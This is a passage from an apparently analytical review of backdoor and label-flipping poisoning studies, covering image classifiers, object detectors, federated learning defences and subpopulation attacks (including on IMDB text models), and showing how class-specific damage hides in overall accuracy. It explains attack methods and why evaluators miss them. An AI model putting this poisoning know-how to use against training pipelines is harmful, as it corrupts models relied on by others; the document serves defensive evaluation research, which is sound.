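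These results rule out a collapse like the one in the one-pixel attack, but not a smaller loss. Barni and colleagues don't give the clean network's accuracy for each sign, so accuracy on one sign could have fallen from 99% to 95%. The test set was large enough to detect a loss of that size, since with about 450 images per sign the standard error at 95% is about 1 point.

### The target class measured separately

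In *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared recall for the target class with a clean control. They added a faint noise pattern to 0.6%, 1% or 2% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all of them aeroplanes (6%, 10% or 20% of that class). The table gives overall accuracy followed by recall for aeroplanes, in per cent, for two networks. Trigger strength is the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255. Each figure is an average over three runs, rounded to a whole number.

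| Network | Trigger strength | Clean control | 6% of class marked | 10% marked | 20% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 8 | 92 / 92 | 91 / 92 | 91 / 92 | 93 / 90 |
| VGG16 | 16 | 92 / 92 | 92 / 92 | 91 / 91 | 91 / 90 |
| VGG16 | 24 | 92 / 92 | 91 / 92 | 90 / 91 | 91 / 92 |
| VGG16 | 32 | 92 / 92 | 90 / 92 | 92 / 89 | 91 / 90 |
| ResNet18 | 8 | 93 / 94 | 93 / 92 | 92 / 92 | 90 / 93 |
| ResNet18 | 16 | 93 / 94 | 93 / 93 | 91 / 93 | 93 / 92 |
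| ResNet18 | 24 | 93 / 94 | 92 / 92 | 92 / 92 | 91 / 91 |
| ResNet18 | 32 | 93 / 94 | 92 / 91 | 92 / 92 | 90 / 90 |

For a third network, WRN34-10, they report results only for strength 16 with 10% of the class marked. Overall accuracy fell from 94% to 92%, and recall for aeroplanes fell from 95% to 93%. They also targeted each of the ten classes in turn and describe the results as quite uniform.

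Most of these differences are too small to interpret. With 1,000 test images of aeroplanes, the difference between two recalls near 93% has a standard error of about 1.1 points if the scores are independent, and rounding can change the difference by up to another point. Some training noise also seems to remain after averaging three runs, because overall accuracy for ResNet18 at strength 16 was 93%, 91% and 93% as the marked share rose.

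Across its twelve settings, VGG16 lost an average of 0.8 points of accuracy overall and 0.9 points on aeroplanes. ResNet18 lost an average of 1.3 points overall and 2.1 points on aeroplanes. The largest loss on aeroplanes, from 94% to 90%, is about three standard errors, but overall accuracy fell by 3 points in the same setting. So Yu and colleagues' data show little sign of damage concentrated on the target class when the attacker marks up to a fifth of its images.

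A second experiment marked 1,000 to 4,000 of the 5,000 aeroplanes with each of nine triggers. Three triggers were random noise, three blended in a faint copy of an image from another class, and three came from Yu and colleagues' method. All these results are for ResNet18, again with overall accuracy first and recall for aeroplanes second.

| Trigger | 20% of class marked | 40% marked | 60% marked | 80% marked |
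|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, strength 8 | 92 / 91 | 92 / 91 | 91 / 90 | 90 / 88 |
| Random noise, strength 16 | 91 / 92 | 91 / 91 | 90 / 90 | 90 / 88 |
| Random noise, strength 32 | 91 / 92 | 90 / 89 | 89 / 89 | 89 / 87 |
| Blended image, 5% | 92 / 91 | 91 / 91 | 92 / 90 | 90 / 89 |
| Blended image, 15% | 91 / 92 | 90 / 91 | 90 / 90 | 89 / 89 |
| Blended image, 25% | 92 / 90 | 91 / 90 | 89 / 89 | 88 / 87 |
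| Own method, strength 8 | 92 / 93 | 91 / 92 | 91 / 91 | 90 / 89 |
| Own method, strength 16 | 92 / 92 | 90 / 91 | 90 / 89 | 89 / 88 |
| Own method, strength 32 | 90 / 90 | 91 / 90 | 90 / 89 | 90 / 88 |

Yu and colleagues describe the decline as small, which is fair for overall accuracy, but the attack hurt the target class, aeroplanes, slightly more than the rest. As the marked share rose from 20% to 80%, recall for aeroplanes fell with all nine triggers, by an average of 3.3 points, while the other nine classes lost an average of 1.9 points. With 80% of the class marked, recall was about 6 points lower for aeroplanes and about 3 points lower for the other classes than with the clean ResNet18 in the first experiment.

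Even with 80% of the class marked, the network recognised about 88% of ordinary aeroplanes, apparently because the 1,000 unmarked examples were enough for it to learn the class. The one-pixel attack left no unmarked examples. The two studies used different triggers and networks, but together they suggest that the damage grows slowly at first and becomes severe only when very few unmarked examples remain.

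A theorem by Yu and colleagues fits this picture. If the attacker marks a share $\alpha$ of the target class, and the training set has $N$ images, then with high probability

$$\text{clean error}\;\le\;\frac{4-2\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\text{error on the poisoned training set}+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right)$$

for a network of fixed size. The multiplier is 4.2 when $\alpha$ is 10% and 12 when it is 80%, and it grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 100%. The proof picks out a subset of the poisoned training set that is equivalent to an ordinary random sample, which is impossible if one class has no ordinary examples left. The theorem limits only the average error over all classes, so it does not show which class would suffer.

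### A dirty-label attack that left every digit intact

Dirty-label attacks can also leave a class's ordinary examples in place. In *BadNets* (2017), an early paper on image backdoors, the attacker added triggered copies of MNIST digits to the training set and kept the originals with their true labels. In one version, the false label of each copy was the next digit up. *BadNets* reports the clean error for every digit, in per cent, alongside a control:

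| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean control | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 1.19 |
| Backdoored | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The largest rise in error, for the digit 4, is 0.20 percentage points, or two images in a thousand. Error on the digit 9 fell by the same amount. Chance could explain every increase, even though the backdoor worked on more than 99% of triggered images.

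The conditions made damage unlikely. The trigger lit up pixels in a corner that is always dark in ordinary MNIST images, so no clean digit resembled a triggered one. The network also made very few errors, so few ordinary digits can have been close to a decision boundary. *BadNets* also reports accuracy by class for a traffic sign detector, but it compares only the averages when it discusses clean images.

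### Rare classes have fewer examples to spare

Rare classes should be more vulnerable if the number of remaining ordinary examples matters. In *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2024) attacked networks trained on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class had 50 times as many images as the smallest, or 5,000 versus 100 if the largest class keeps all of its images.

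Pang and colleagues report clean accuracy separately for the three most common classes, the three in the middle and the four rarest. They include no clean control in these comparisons, but they repeat each attack with target classes from each group, so readers can compare a group's accuracy when it contains the target with its accuracy when the target is in another group.

Two of the attacks, SIG and LC, are clean-label. SIG uses the wave pattern of Barni and colleagues. LC distorts images to make their content harder to learn, then marks their corners. According to the 2026 supplement to *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations*, both marked half of the target class. The supplement also reports results for the attacks on networks trained with logit adjustment, a correction that favours rare classes. In each table cell, the first figure is the group's clean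 accuracy in per cent when the group contains the target class, and the second is its average clean accuracy when the target is in one of the other two groups.

| Attack | Common classes | Medium classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC | 94.0 / 94.6 | 74.2 / 76.8 | 66.3 / 68.0 |
| SIG | 92.0 / 93.3 | 70.2 / 74.4 | 57.6 / 62.1 |
| LC, logit adjustment | 89.7 / 91.8 | 76.3 / 78.8 | 82.6 / 83.9 |
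| SIG, logit adjustment | 89.3 / 91.7 | 75.0 / 78.8 | 80.8 / 83.2 |

In all twelve comparisons, the group had its lowest accuracy when it contained the target class. Each comparison would come out that way by chance one time in three. The largest difference was 4.5 points, for SIG on the rare classes. That group has four classes, so if the loss were confined to the target class, that class would lose about 18 points, while overall accuracy would fall by only 1.8 points. SIG's average attack success rate for rare targets was only 41%.

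The pattern does not always appear. With a vision transformer pretrained on a much larger image collection, the differences shrank to less than 1 point and the pattern disappeared for LC, possibly because such a network needs fewer ordinary examples of each class. There was no consistent pattern on a small subset of ImageNet or on a 100-class data set, where a target class makes up only about a thirty-third of its group. The two established dirty-label attacks that Pang and colleagues tested did not produce the pattern even on CIFAR-10.

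Pang and colleagues conclude instead that stronger triggers reduce accuracy on rare classes. With their own attack, rare-class accuracy fell from 66.0% to 61.4% as they raised the trigger's strength from 0.05 to 0.2, while accuracy on common classes rose from 92.1% to 94.2%. But rare-class accuracy was also low, at 61.6%, with a strength of 0.01, where the attack worked on only 39% of triggered images. When they repeated the test with a different target class, in the supplement, rare-class accuracy rose from 60.0% with the weakest trigger to 64.3% with the strongest. The original decline may only be variation between training runs.

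An attacker can also exploit imbalance by relabelling images of rare classes as common ones. *RPP* (2026) found that, at the same poisoning rate, imbalanced training sets were more susceptible to backdoors than balanced ones. That finding concerns how well the trigger works, but such an attack could also reduce accuracy on clean images. The loss of recall in the source class should grow with the share of its images that are relabelled, and 50 false labels are 1% of a class of 5,000 but half of a class of 100.

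### Shifted predictions in object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and assigns it a class. It first generates many candidate boxes, then discards duplicates in a step called non-maximum suppression (NMS). In *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that backdoors change how often each class appears among the candidate boxes, even on images without a trigger.

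In a clean detector, the class frequencies among the candidates roughly match those in the training data. Wang and colleagues count the candidates in each class, ignoring those with a confidence below 0.0005, and compare the resulting frequencies $B$ with the training frequencies $R$. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$D=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(B\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(B+R),$$

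where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. $D$ is zero when the frequencies match. The method flags a detector as backdoored if $D$ exceeds a threshold.

The tests covered 288 detectors, 216 of them backdoored, across two network designs, two data sets and three types of attack. The method distinguished backdoored from clean detectors with an average accuracy of 97%, where guessing would give 50%. Attacks that made objects look like a target class raised that class's frequency on clean images, and an attack that made objects of one class disappear lowered the frequency of that class. Attacks meant to flood the image with false objects, or hide everything in it, shifted the frequencies of many classes at once.

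The 97% is probably optimistic, because Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the same detectors. They also chose their defaults after comparing several ways of preparing the test images and several confidence cut-offs, which affected accuracy. For the Faster R-CNN design on the smaller data set, accuracy was 96% with cropped images of single objects and 68% with whole images. Raising the confidence cut-off to 0.01 lowered accuracy from 96% to 76%.

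A fairer measure, which does not depend on the threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored detector has a higher $D$ than a randomly chosen clean one. This probability ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 in the main experiments and averaged 0.87 in 18 further settings with 360 additional detectors.

A shift among the candidates may not damage a class, because nearly all of the low-confidence candidates could disappear before the final output, leaving the detector's answers unchanged. Wang and colleagues kept only backdoored detectors that scored above 0.6 on clean images in mean average precision, a standard accuracy measure. Because this measure averages over classes, a detector could meet the requirement despite large losses in a single class. Their result shows that a backdoor can change how a detector treats clean images in a class-specific way, and comparing final accuracy for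 each class would show whether that does any harm.

### When the trigger is already in ordinary images

All the attacks so far add something artificial to an image. In a clean-image backdoor, the attacker changes only the labels of training images, and the trigger is a feature that some images already have. For example, the attacker could relabel every photograph taken on a cloudy day as a target class, and the network would learn to assign cloudy scenes to that class. The attack therefore causes errors on clean inputs by design, and these errors should be concentrated on inputs that have the feature.

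*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) tests a less visible feature. The attacker scores each image by a weighted sum of the pixel values in its bottom-right corner and relabels the 5% of training images with the highest scores as the target class. These images originally had labels spread fairly evenly over the other classes, so they do not stand out as a group.

The paper measures errors on unmodified test images that have the feature but do not belong to the target class. A simple network trained on MNIST assigned 61% of these images to the target class. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network did so for 90% of them and a transformer for 63%. An untrained network would do so about 10% of the time. Both CIFAR-10 networks made this error less often on images that the attacker had altered to have the feature, at 48% for the convolutional network and 39% for the transformer.

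A backdoor can make a model misclassify ordinary images even when the backdoor is of little use to the attacker. When the attacker relabelled only 2% of the CIFAR-10 training images, most of the deliberately altered images no longer triggered the backdoor, but images with the natural feature were still highly likely to trigger it.

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* does not compare these error rates with a clean control or report accuracy separately for images without the feature. The damage to the attacked group is too large to doubt, but the damage to other images is unknown.

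A rough calculation shows how such damage can go unnoticed. If 5% of test images have the feature, about 4.5% of the test set has it and belongs to a class other than the target. If the network assigns 90% of those images to the target class, these errors affect about 4% of the test set. If the feature is equally common in every class, each of the nine other classes loses at most about 4.5 points of recall. A per-class table would show a small, even decline across those classes, while accuracy on the affected images is 10% or less. An evaluator would have to group the test images by the feature to find the damage, but only the attacker knows what the feature is.

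## Label flipping in federated learning and the loss of one class

Label flipping that turns one class into another shows up in a table of recall by class, unlike the clean-image backdoor. Several studies have looked for this damage in federated learning, which trains one model on data held by many participants, such as phones or hospitals. In each round, a server sends the current model to some participants, who train it on their own data and send back the result. The server averages the returned models to get the model for the next round. The data stay with the participants, so the server cannot check the labels.

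### Accuracy and source recall side by side

Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, reported recall for the source class alongside overall accuracy. They divided the training images from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, at random among 50 participants. Training ran for 200 rounds, with five participants in each. Between 2% and 50% of the participants were malicious and relabelled all their source-class images as the target class. On each data set, they tried one pair of classes that a clean model often confused, one that it rarely confused and one in between. Most results are averages over ten runs.

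When 40% of participants were malicious and relabelled dogs as cats, overall accuracy fell from 78.3% with no attack to 74.4%, and recall for dogs fell from about 69% to zero. Someone who saw only the overall accuracy might blame a poor training run.

Dog images make up a tenth of the test set, so losing 69 points of recall on them should by itself lower overall accuracy by 6.9 points. Overall accuracy fell by only 3.9 points, so the other nine classes must have gained about 30 points of recall in total, which offset more than 40% of the damage.

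Tolpegin and colleagues don't say which classes gained in that experiment, but they give the changes at their default setting, where 10% of participants are malicious. The last column below comes from applying the accuracy identity to their figures. All changes are in percentage points.

| Source → target | Source recall | Target recall | Other eight classes, summed | Implied overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
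| Aeroplane → bird | −6.28 | +1.58 | +0.34 | −0.44 |
| Automobile → truck | −6.22 | +2.28 | +0.16 | −0.38 |
| Dog → cat | −6.12 | +3.00 | +0.17 | −0.30 |
| Trouser → dress | −2.23 | +0.25 | +0.01 | −0.20 |
| Coat → shirt | −9.96 | +2.40 | +0.09 | −0.75 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | −8.87 | +2.59 | +0.20 | −0.61 |

Nearly all of the gain went to the target class, as the Gaussian model would predict. This gain offset between about an eighth (for trousers) and about half (for dogs) of the source class's effect on the average. Tolpegin and colleagues attribute the vast majority of the fall in accuracy to the source class, which understates its effect, because the source class's loss alone would have lowered accuracy by more than it actually fell.

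*Federated Art Chase* (2026) found almost no cancellation in a similar attack. Ten simulated participants trained only the last layer of a network that already classified hand-drawn sketches with about 97.6% accuracy. When all ten relabelled their circles as doughnuts, the network classified 97.8% of test circles as doughnuts, up from 0.6% without the attack. Circles were a tenth of the test set, so the extra errors alone would have lowered overall accuracy by 9.72 points, and it fell by 9.70.

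The difference probably arises because the sketch classifier had little room to improve its accuracy on doughnuts, while the CIFAR-10 model misclassified more than a fifth of its test images even without an attack. If so, the loss of a class is harder to detect from overall accuracy in a mediocre model than in a good one.

Averages can also hide damage in models that generate images. Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, studied federated generators that produce an image of a requested class. They found that the semantic damage from label flipping grows linearly with the strength of the poison, while the deviation from the true target distribution grows only with the square of that strength. A weak attack is therefore hard to detect with quality measures that ignore labels. The Gaussian classifier showed the same pattern,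 with a linear loss in the source class and a quadratic loss in the average.

### How much of the class the attackers relabel

The number of malicious participants can be a poor guide to the damage. In one run of *Federated Art Chase*, half of the participants were malicious but held only 21% of the circles, and the share of circles classified as doughnuts stayed at 0.6%. In another, three malicious participants held 64% of the circles. The network classified 12.6% of test circles as doughnuts, and overall accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Tolpegin and colleagues divided their data at random, so the share of malicious participants in their experiments was about the same as the share of relabelled source images.

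A short calculation shows why the relabelled share matters. Suppose the attackers relabel a share $q$ of the source class. For a given image, let $s$ be the probability that it truly belongs to the source class and $t$ the probability that it belongs to the target class. Among training images like this one, a fraction $(1-q)s$ now has the source label and $t+qs$ has the target label. A perfect learner prefers the source class only if

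$$(1-2q)\,s>t .$$

For the model to predict the source class, that class must be 1.25 times as probable as the target class when $q$ is 0.1, and five times as probable when $q$ is 0.4. The model therefore misclassifies ambiguous source-class images first, and still classifies clear ones correctly until the attackers relabel half of the class.

The circles fit this pattern at 21%. At 64%, a perfect learner would misclassify every circle, but the network had first been trained on clean data, and its error on circles was still rising when training stopped after 50 rounds. The participants' circles were also unusually hard examples, so relabelling them may have taught the network less about ordinary circles.

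The model classified dogs less accurately than the calculation predicts. With 40% of participants malicious, it should still have classified clear examples correctly. One possible reason is that the server averaged only five models per round. If it chose participants at random, malicious ones would have been in the majority in 31% of rounds.

### Damage that comes and goes during training

The damage depends heavily on who participated most recently. When Tolpegin and colleagues allowed malicious participants only in the first 75 rounds, recall on the source class fell and then recovered, and the final models were about as good as clean ones. In a few runs on CIFAR-10, recovery took another 50 to 100 rounds. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning*, likewise conclude that honest updates can quickly erase the effects when no malicious participant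 is selected.

When malicious participants joined only after round 75, recall on the source class swung widely from one round to the next. When a round had three or four more of them than the previous round, recall could fall by 40 to 60 points, and it could rise as much when they left. Making malicious participants more likely to be selected than honest ones lowered average recall over the remaining rounds by more than 20 points in some settings.

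A single test at the end of training can therefore mislead. Final recall for dogs averaged 57.5% when at least one malicious participant took part in the last round and 73.1% when none did. For coats, the figures were 51.5% and 89.6%.

The random choice of participants in the last round also makes the averages less certain. When five of 50 participants are malicious and five are chosen per round, at least one malicious participant takes part in 42% of rounds. If every run is scored after its last round, this alone gives a ten-run average for dogs a standard error of about 2.4 points. This variation may explain why Tolpegin and colleagues give the loss for aeroplanes as 10.2 points in one table and 6.3 in another, apparently with the same settings. However, the standard deviation between runs in the second table is at most 1.45 points, which is too small if each run was scored only after its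 last round, so those figures may be averages over several rounds.

### Which classes suffer most

Label flipping might do the most harm to classes that the model already confuses. The table compares how many source images a clean model mistook for the target class with how many percentage points source recall fell at two shares of malicious participants. Each class had 1,000 test images.

| Source → target | Clean confusions | Loss, 30% malicious | Loss, 50% malicious |
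|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane → bird | 16 | 48.3 | 70.5 |
| Automobile → truck | 56 | 36.3 | 54.7 |
| Dog → cat | 200 | 49.5 | 69.2 |
| Trouser → dress | 18 | 40.3 | 42.0 |
| Coat → shirt | 51 | 28.7 | 58.9 |
| Shirt → T-shirt | 118 | 19.9 | 43.4 |

Aeroplanes lost about as much recall as dogs, although the clean model rarely mistook them for birds. When 30% of participants were malicious, shirts lost the least recall of the three clothing classes, although the clean model confused them the most. Tolpegin and colleagues conclude that confusion in a clean model does not necessarily predict vulnerability to label flipping.

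The comparison is slightly uneven because the dog class had only 69.2 points to lose, and it lost all of them. The trouser class was also unusual because it lost only 2.4 points with 20% of participants malicious but 40.3 points with 30%, so a class that withstands a small attack may still collapse under a somewhat larger one. An evaluator who checks only the classes that a clean model confuses could miss the damage.

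### Attacks designed to spare the other classes

An attacker can also destroy one class in ordinary centralised training, where one developer holds all the data. Working in this setting, Zhao and Lao (2020), in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, took a network already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it further on 1,000 images, half of them poisoned. They aimed to make it misclassify trucks without affecting the other classes.

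Relabelling the poisoned trucks as aeroplanes lowered recall for trucks by 8.0 points. Seven of the nine other classes gained slightly, and overall accuracy, calculated from the class figures, fell by only about 0.3 points. Zhao and Lao then also altered the poisoned images, strengthening the features that the network associated with trucks before relabelling the images as aeroplanes. They added correctly labelled images from the other classes to hold recall for those classes steady. Recall for trucks fell by 51.1 points, recall for aeroplanes rose by 7.1, and no other class lost more than 5.3. By the same calculation, overall accuracy fell by about 5.5 points, nearly all of it because of trucks.

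The difference between the two methods depends on the training settings. At ten times the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the network, plain relabelling lowered accuracy on trucks by 41.3 points and the more elaborate attack lowered it by 65.9. Plain relabelling lowered overall accuracy by only about 3 points at that rate. These attackers had a considerable advantage because they controlled half of the new training data and knew the network.

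The same method lowered recall by 62 points for one class of ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. That class makes up a thousandth of a balanced test set, so the drop would reduce overall accuracy by 0.06 points. Zhao and Lao suggest periodically checking a model's accuracy or loss as a countermeasure, but on ImageNet defenders would have to check each class separately.

### Defences tested on the source class

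In some applications, the system exists to detect the source class. *BRFID* (2026) studies federated detection of network intrusions, where a malicious participant relabels attack traffic as harmless to reduce the detection rate for attacks as a class. Attack traffic makes up roughly 20% of the paper's data, so a detector that missed every attack could still be about 80% accurate.

Most defences try to identify malicious participants from the models they send back. Tolpegin and colleagues compared the last-layer weights for the source class and found that honest and malicious updates formed visibly separate groups. But they did not report recall for that class after removing the malicious group.

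In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022) measured both overall accuracy and source-class accuracy after applying a defence. Their method finds the two classes whose last-layer weights change the most, groups participants by those changes, and discards the suspicious group. They averaged both accuracies over the last ten rounds. They also measured how much source-class accuracy varied during training, as its standard deviation divided by its mean.

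On CIFAR-10, with data split evenly at random and 40% of participants malicious, this ratio was 0.14 for their defence, close to the 0.13 without an attack. It was 0.26 for plain averaging and 1.25 for Multi-Krum, an older defence that keeps the updates closest to one another. On film reviews, when 40% of participants relabelled positive reviews as negative, the ratio was undefined for Multi-Krum because the model recognised no positive reviews in any round. Plain averaging did better, so a defence can be worse for the source class than no defence.

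Attack success rate cannot replace source recall here. In tests where each participant held only one digit, taking the median of the updates often gave an attack success rate of zero, yet accuracy on the source class was poor. The attack success rate in these tests counts only source images assigned to the target class, so it misses those assigned to other wrong classes.

*GShield* (2025) compares defences on source recall and the F1 score, a combination of precision and recall that many papers report instead of accuracy. Its method learns in the early rounds what normal updates look like, then discards later updates that differ too much. FLAME, an established alternative, groups similar updates and adds noise. The table gives F1 followed by source recall in per cent, with 25% of participants malicious and five attack-free rounds at the start.

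| Data set | Krum | FLAME | GShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet traffic | 0.711 / 0.2 | 0.721 / 0.2 | 0.876 / 76.8 |
| Network intrusions | 0.975 / 54.0 | 0.974 / 54.9 | 0.981 / 83.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.837 / 80.5 | 0.851 / 85.0 | 0.863 / 92.3 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.976 / 86.8 | 0.983 / 87.3 | 0.984 / 97.9 |

On the intrusion data, Krum and GShield had nearly the same F1 score, but their recall on the source class differed by 30 percentage points. A defence can even score higher overall while recognising less of the source class. On the digits, with 15% of participants malicious, FLAME had a higher F1 score than GShield (0.985 against 0.983) but recognised only 90% of the source class, compared with 99% for GShield.

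However, individual figures in these comparisons are unreliable. On the darknet data, source recall under a defence that discards extreme values before averaging rose from 15% to 76% and then fell to 27% as the share of malicious participants went from 5% to 10% to 15%. The tables give no measure of uncertainty. They also omit source recall without an attack, so readers cannot tell how much of the original recall GShield restored. GShield also depends on having several rounds without attackers at the start.

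A server with some clean data of its own does not need that assumption. *Federated Art Chase* tested FLTrust, in which the server computes an update from clean data, here 1,000 sketches, and gives more weight to participants' updates that point in the same direction. With 64% of the circles relabelled, FLTrust reduced the share of circles classified as doughnuts from 12.6% to 0.8%, close to the 0.6% without an attack. Overall accuracy rose from 96.5% to 97.6%. When every participant was malicious, FLTrust made no difference to the final result, because it could only reweight one poisoned update against another. Each of these results comes from a single run.

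### Studies that report only overall accuracy

Other recent work does not show how label flipping affects individual classes. *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack* (2024) plots overall accuracy for seven kinds of model and leaves attacks on a specific class to future research. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) also gives only overall accuracy in its comparison of defences. With half of the participants malicious, its own defence reached 64.9% on CIFAR-10, against 67.0% without an attack. If the whole difference came from one of the ten classes, accuracy on that class would have fallen by 21 percentage points.

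The *AntiFLipper* defence (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) reached 70.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% of participants malicious and the data split evenly at random. The attackers swapped labels within five pairs of classes, so they attacked all ten classes at once. The paper reports overall accuracy, average test loss and computing time, none of which shows whether every class recovered.

That attack was also easier to detect than one on a single class. Each participant reports how accurately the current model predicts its local labels, and the defence penalises a low score by the square of its distance from the average. A good model gets almost every label wrong for a participant who has swapped them all, but only about a tenth wrong for one who has relabelled one class of ten. The second participant would therefore receive roughly a hundredth of the first's penalty in each round. Rahman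 and colleagues acknowledge that targeted partial flips could weaken the signal their method relies on, but they did not test any.

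## Poisoning aimed at a subpopulation

An attacker can also flip labels for only part of a class. If the poisoned model fails on one kind of dog, its correct answers on other dogs hide much of the damage, even in a table of recall by class. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues introduced a general method for such attacks. They tested it on images, text and census records, and measured the damage inside and outside the attacked group.

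The attacker can add examples to the training set but cannot alter or remove existing ones. The attacker does not know the exact training data or the trained model's parameters, but has a separate sample of similar data.

### Defining the group and the damage

Let $F(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ belongs to the attacked group and 0 if it does not. Let $f_c$ be the clean control model, $f_p$ the poisoned model and $y$ the true label. Then

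$$\text{damage to the attacked group}=P(f_p(x)\ne y\mid F(x)=1)-P(f_c(x)\ne y\mid F(x)=1),$$

$$\text{damage elsewhere}=P(f_p(x)\ne y\mid F(x)=0)-P(f_c(x)\ne y\mid F(x)=0).$$

Jagielski and colleagues call the loss of accuracy on the targeted subpopulation "target damage" and the loss on all other data "collateral damage". The attacker wants target damage to be large and collateral damage to be close to zero.

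The function $F$ can come from annotations. The FeatureMatch method selects all inputs with a given combination of annotated attributes, such as race and age band. This suits an attacker who wants to harm a particular group of people, and an evaluator with the same annotations can check that group.

The other method, ClusterMatch, needs no annotations. The attacker trains a network on the separate sample, takes the network's internal representation of each input, and compresses it to a few dimensions. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, then divides the inputs into, for example, 100 clusters. The clusters only loosely match categories that people would name. In a set of face photographs, one cluster contained mainly older white men, and another mixed bearded men with men who had darker skin. An ordinary breakdown by age, race or gender would not list such a group separately.

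Clusters based on the network's later layers were easier to attack. On CIFAR-10, the five worst-hit clusters lost an average of 18.7 percentage points of accuracy when they came from raw pixels and 32.7 points when they came from the last layer tested. This is likely because the later layers group together images that the network treats alike.

In the basic attack, the attacker takes examples of the group from the separate sample, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training set. The poison ratio $r$ is the number of added examples divided by the number of genuine training examples in the group. With $r=1$ and a group of 150 in a training set of 25,000, the attacker adds 150 poisoned examples, equal to 0.6% of the original training set.

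### The worst-hit groups

The table shows damage to the attacked group in percentage points. Each cell gives the figure for the worst-hit group, then the averages over the five and ten worst-hit groups. UTKFace is a set of face photographs, which the models classified by gender. UCI Adult contains US census records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. IMDB contains film reviews, which the model classified as positive or negative.

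| Data and model | Groups from | Clean accuracy | $r=0.5$ | $r=1$ | $r=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, last layer trained | Annotations | 84.6% | 40.0 / 9.4 / 5.4 | 40.0 / 14.0 / 8.6 | 40.0 / 19.2 / 14.4 |
| UCI Adult, small network | Annotations | 83.7% | 31.1 / 14.3 / 10.3 | 46.7 / 21.0 / 14.8 | 25.0 / 19.5 / 16.0 |
| UTKFace, all layers trained | Clusters | 96.3% | 28.6 / 24.4 / 21.8 | 50.0 / 38.5 / 32.9 | 45.5 / 43.2 / 40.5 |
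| IMDB, all layers trained | Clusters | 91.3% | 5.1 / 3.5 / 2.4 | 20.4 / 12.9 / 8.0 | 50.6 / 30.3 / 20.6 |
| CIFAR-10, all layers trained | Clusters | 86.3% | 42.6 / 29.4 / 20.6 | 73.8 / 61.6 / 51.8 | 74.2 / 62.7 / 51.1 |

The largest losses far exceed the class-level losses from ordinary image backdoors, except for the one-pixel attack that marked a whole class. They are not typical of all groups. Jagielski and colleagues ranked the groups by the damage measured after the attacks, so chance inflates these averages by an amount that depends on group size.

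The five CIFAR-10 clusters had an average of 181 training images each. If their share of the test set was the same, they had about 72 test images each. Picking the five largest of 100 purely random differences between two models would give an average of about 12 points for groups of that size, assuming independent errors and typical difficulty. The measured 61.6 points must therefore reflect real damage. By the same calculation, the five largest of 30 random differences would average about 3.5 points on IMDB, so the 3.5 points measured there at $r=0.5$ are no evidence of damage. (These are upper estimates, because both models face the same test inputs.)

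Selecting the worst-hit groups also makes it hard to interpret a test in which the attacker used a different kind of network to form the CIFAR-10 clusters. The five worst-hit groups lost an average of 15.9, 15.7 and 16.1 points at the three poison ratios. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that the attack still works when the attacker doesn't know the victim's network design. But quadrupling the poison barely changed the loss, and random differences alone could produce an average loss of up to about 14 points for groups of that size.

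An attacker has to choose a group before seeing the results. Jagielski and colleagues suggest picking clusters on which a clean model has low confidence. In an earlier version of the paper, the ten least confident CIFAR-10 clusters lost 4.6 points of accuracy on average and the ten most confident lost 0.8, while the five worst-hit clusters lost 12.3. Choosing clusters by low confidence therefore helps find vulnerable groups but misses many of the worst-hit ones.

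### Most of the lost accuracy can lie outside the group

For the five CIFAR-10 clusters at $r=1$, the damage elsewhere averaged 1.3 points. That looks negligible beside 61.6 points, but it applies to a far larger number of images. If each cluster has the same share of the test set as of the 25,000 training images, that share is 0.72%, and the fall in overall accuracy is

$$0.0072\times 61.6+0.9928\times 1.3\approx 0.45+1.29=1.74\text{ points}.$$

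About three quarters of the extra errors fall outside the attacked cluster. In a test set of 10,000 images, the poison causes about 45 extra errors inside the cluster and 129 outside it.

These 129 errors may not be spread evenly. The cluster borders on other images of the same class, and the poison could easily push some of them across the boundary too. If the cluster and all the extra errors belonged to one class, the rest of that class would lose about 14 points of recall. If the errors outside the cluster were spread evenly, the cluster's class as a whole would lose about 6 points, and a table of recall by class would not show that recall on a few dozen of its images had fallen ten times as much.

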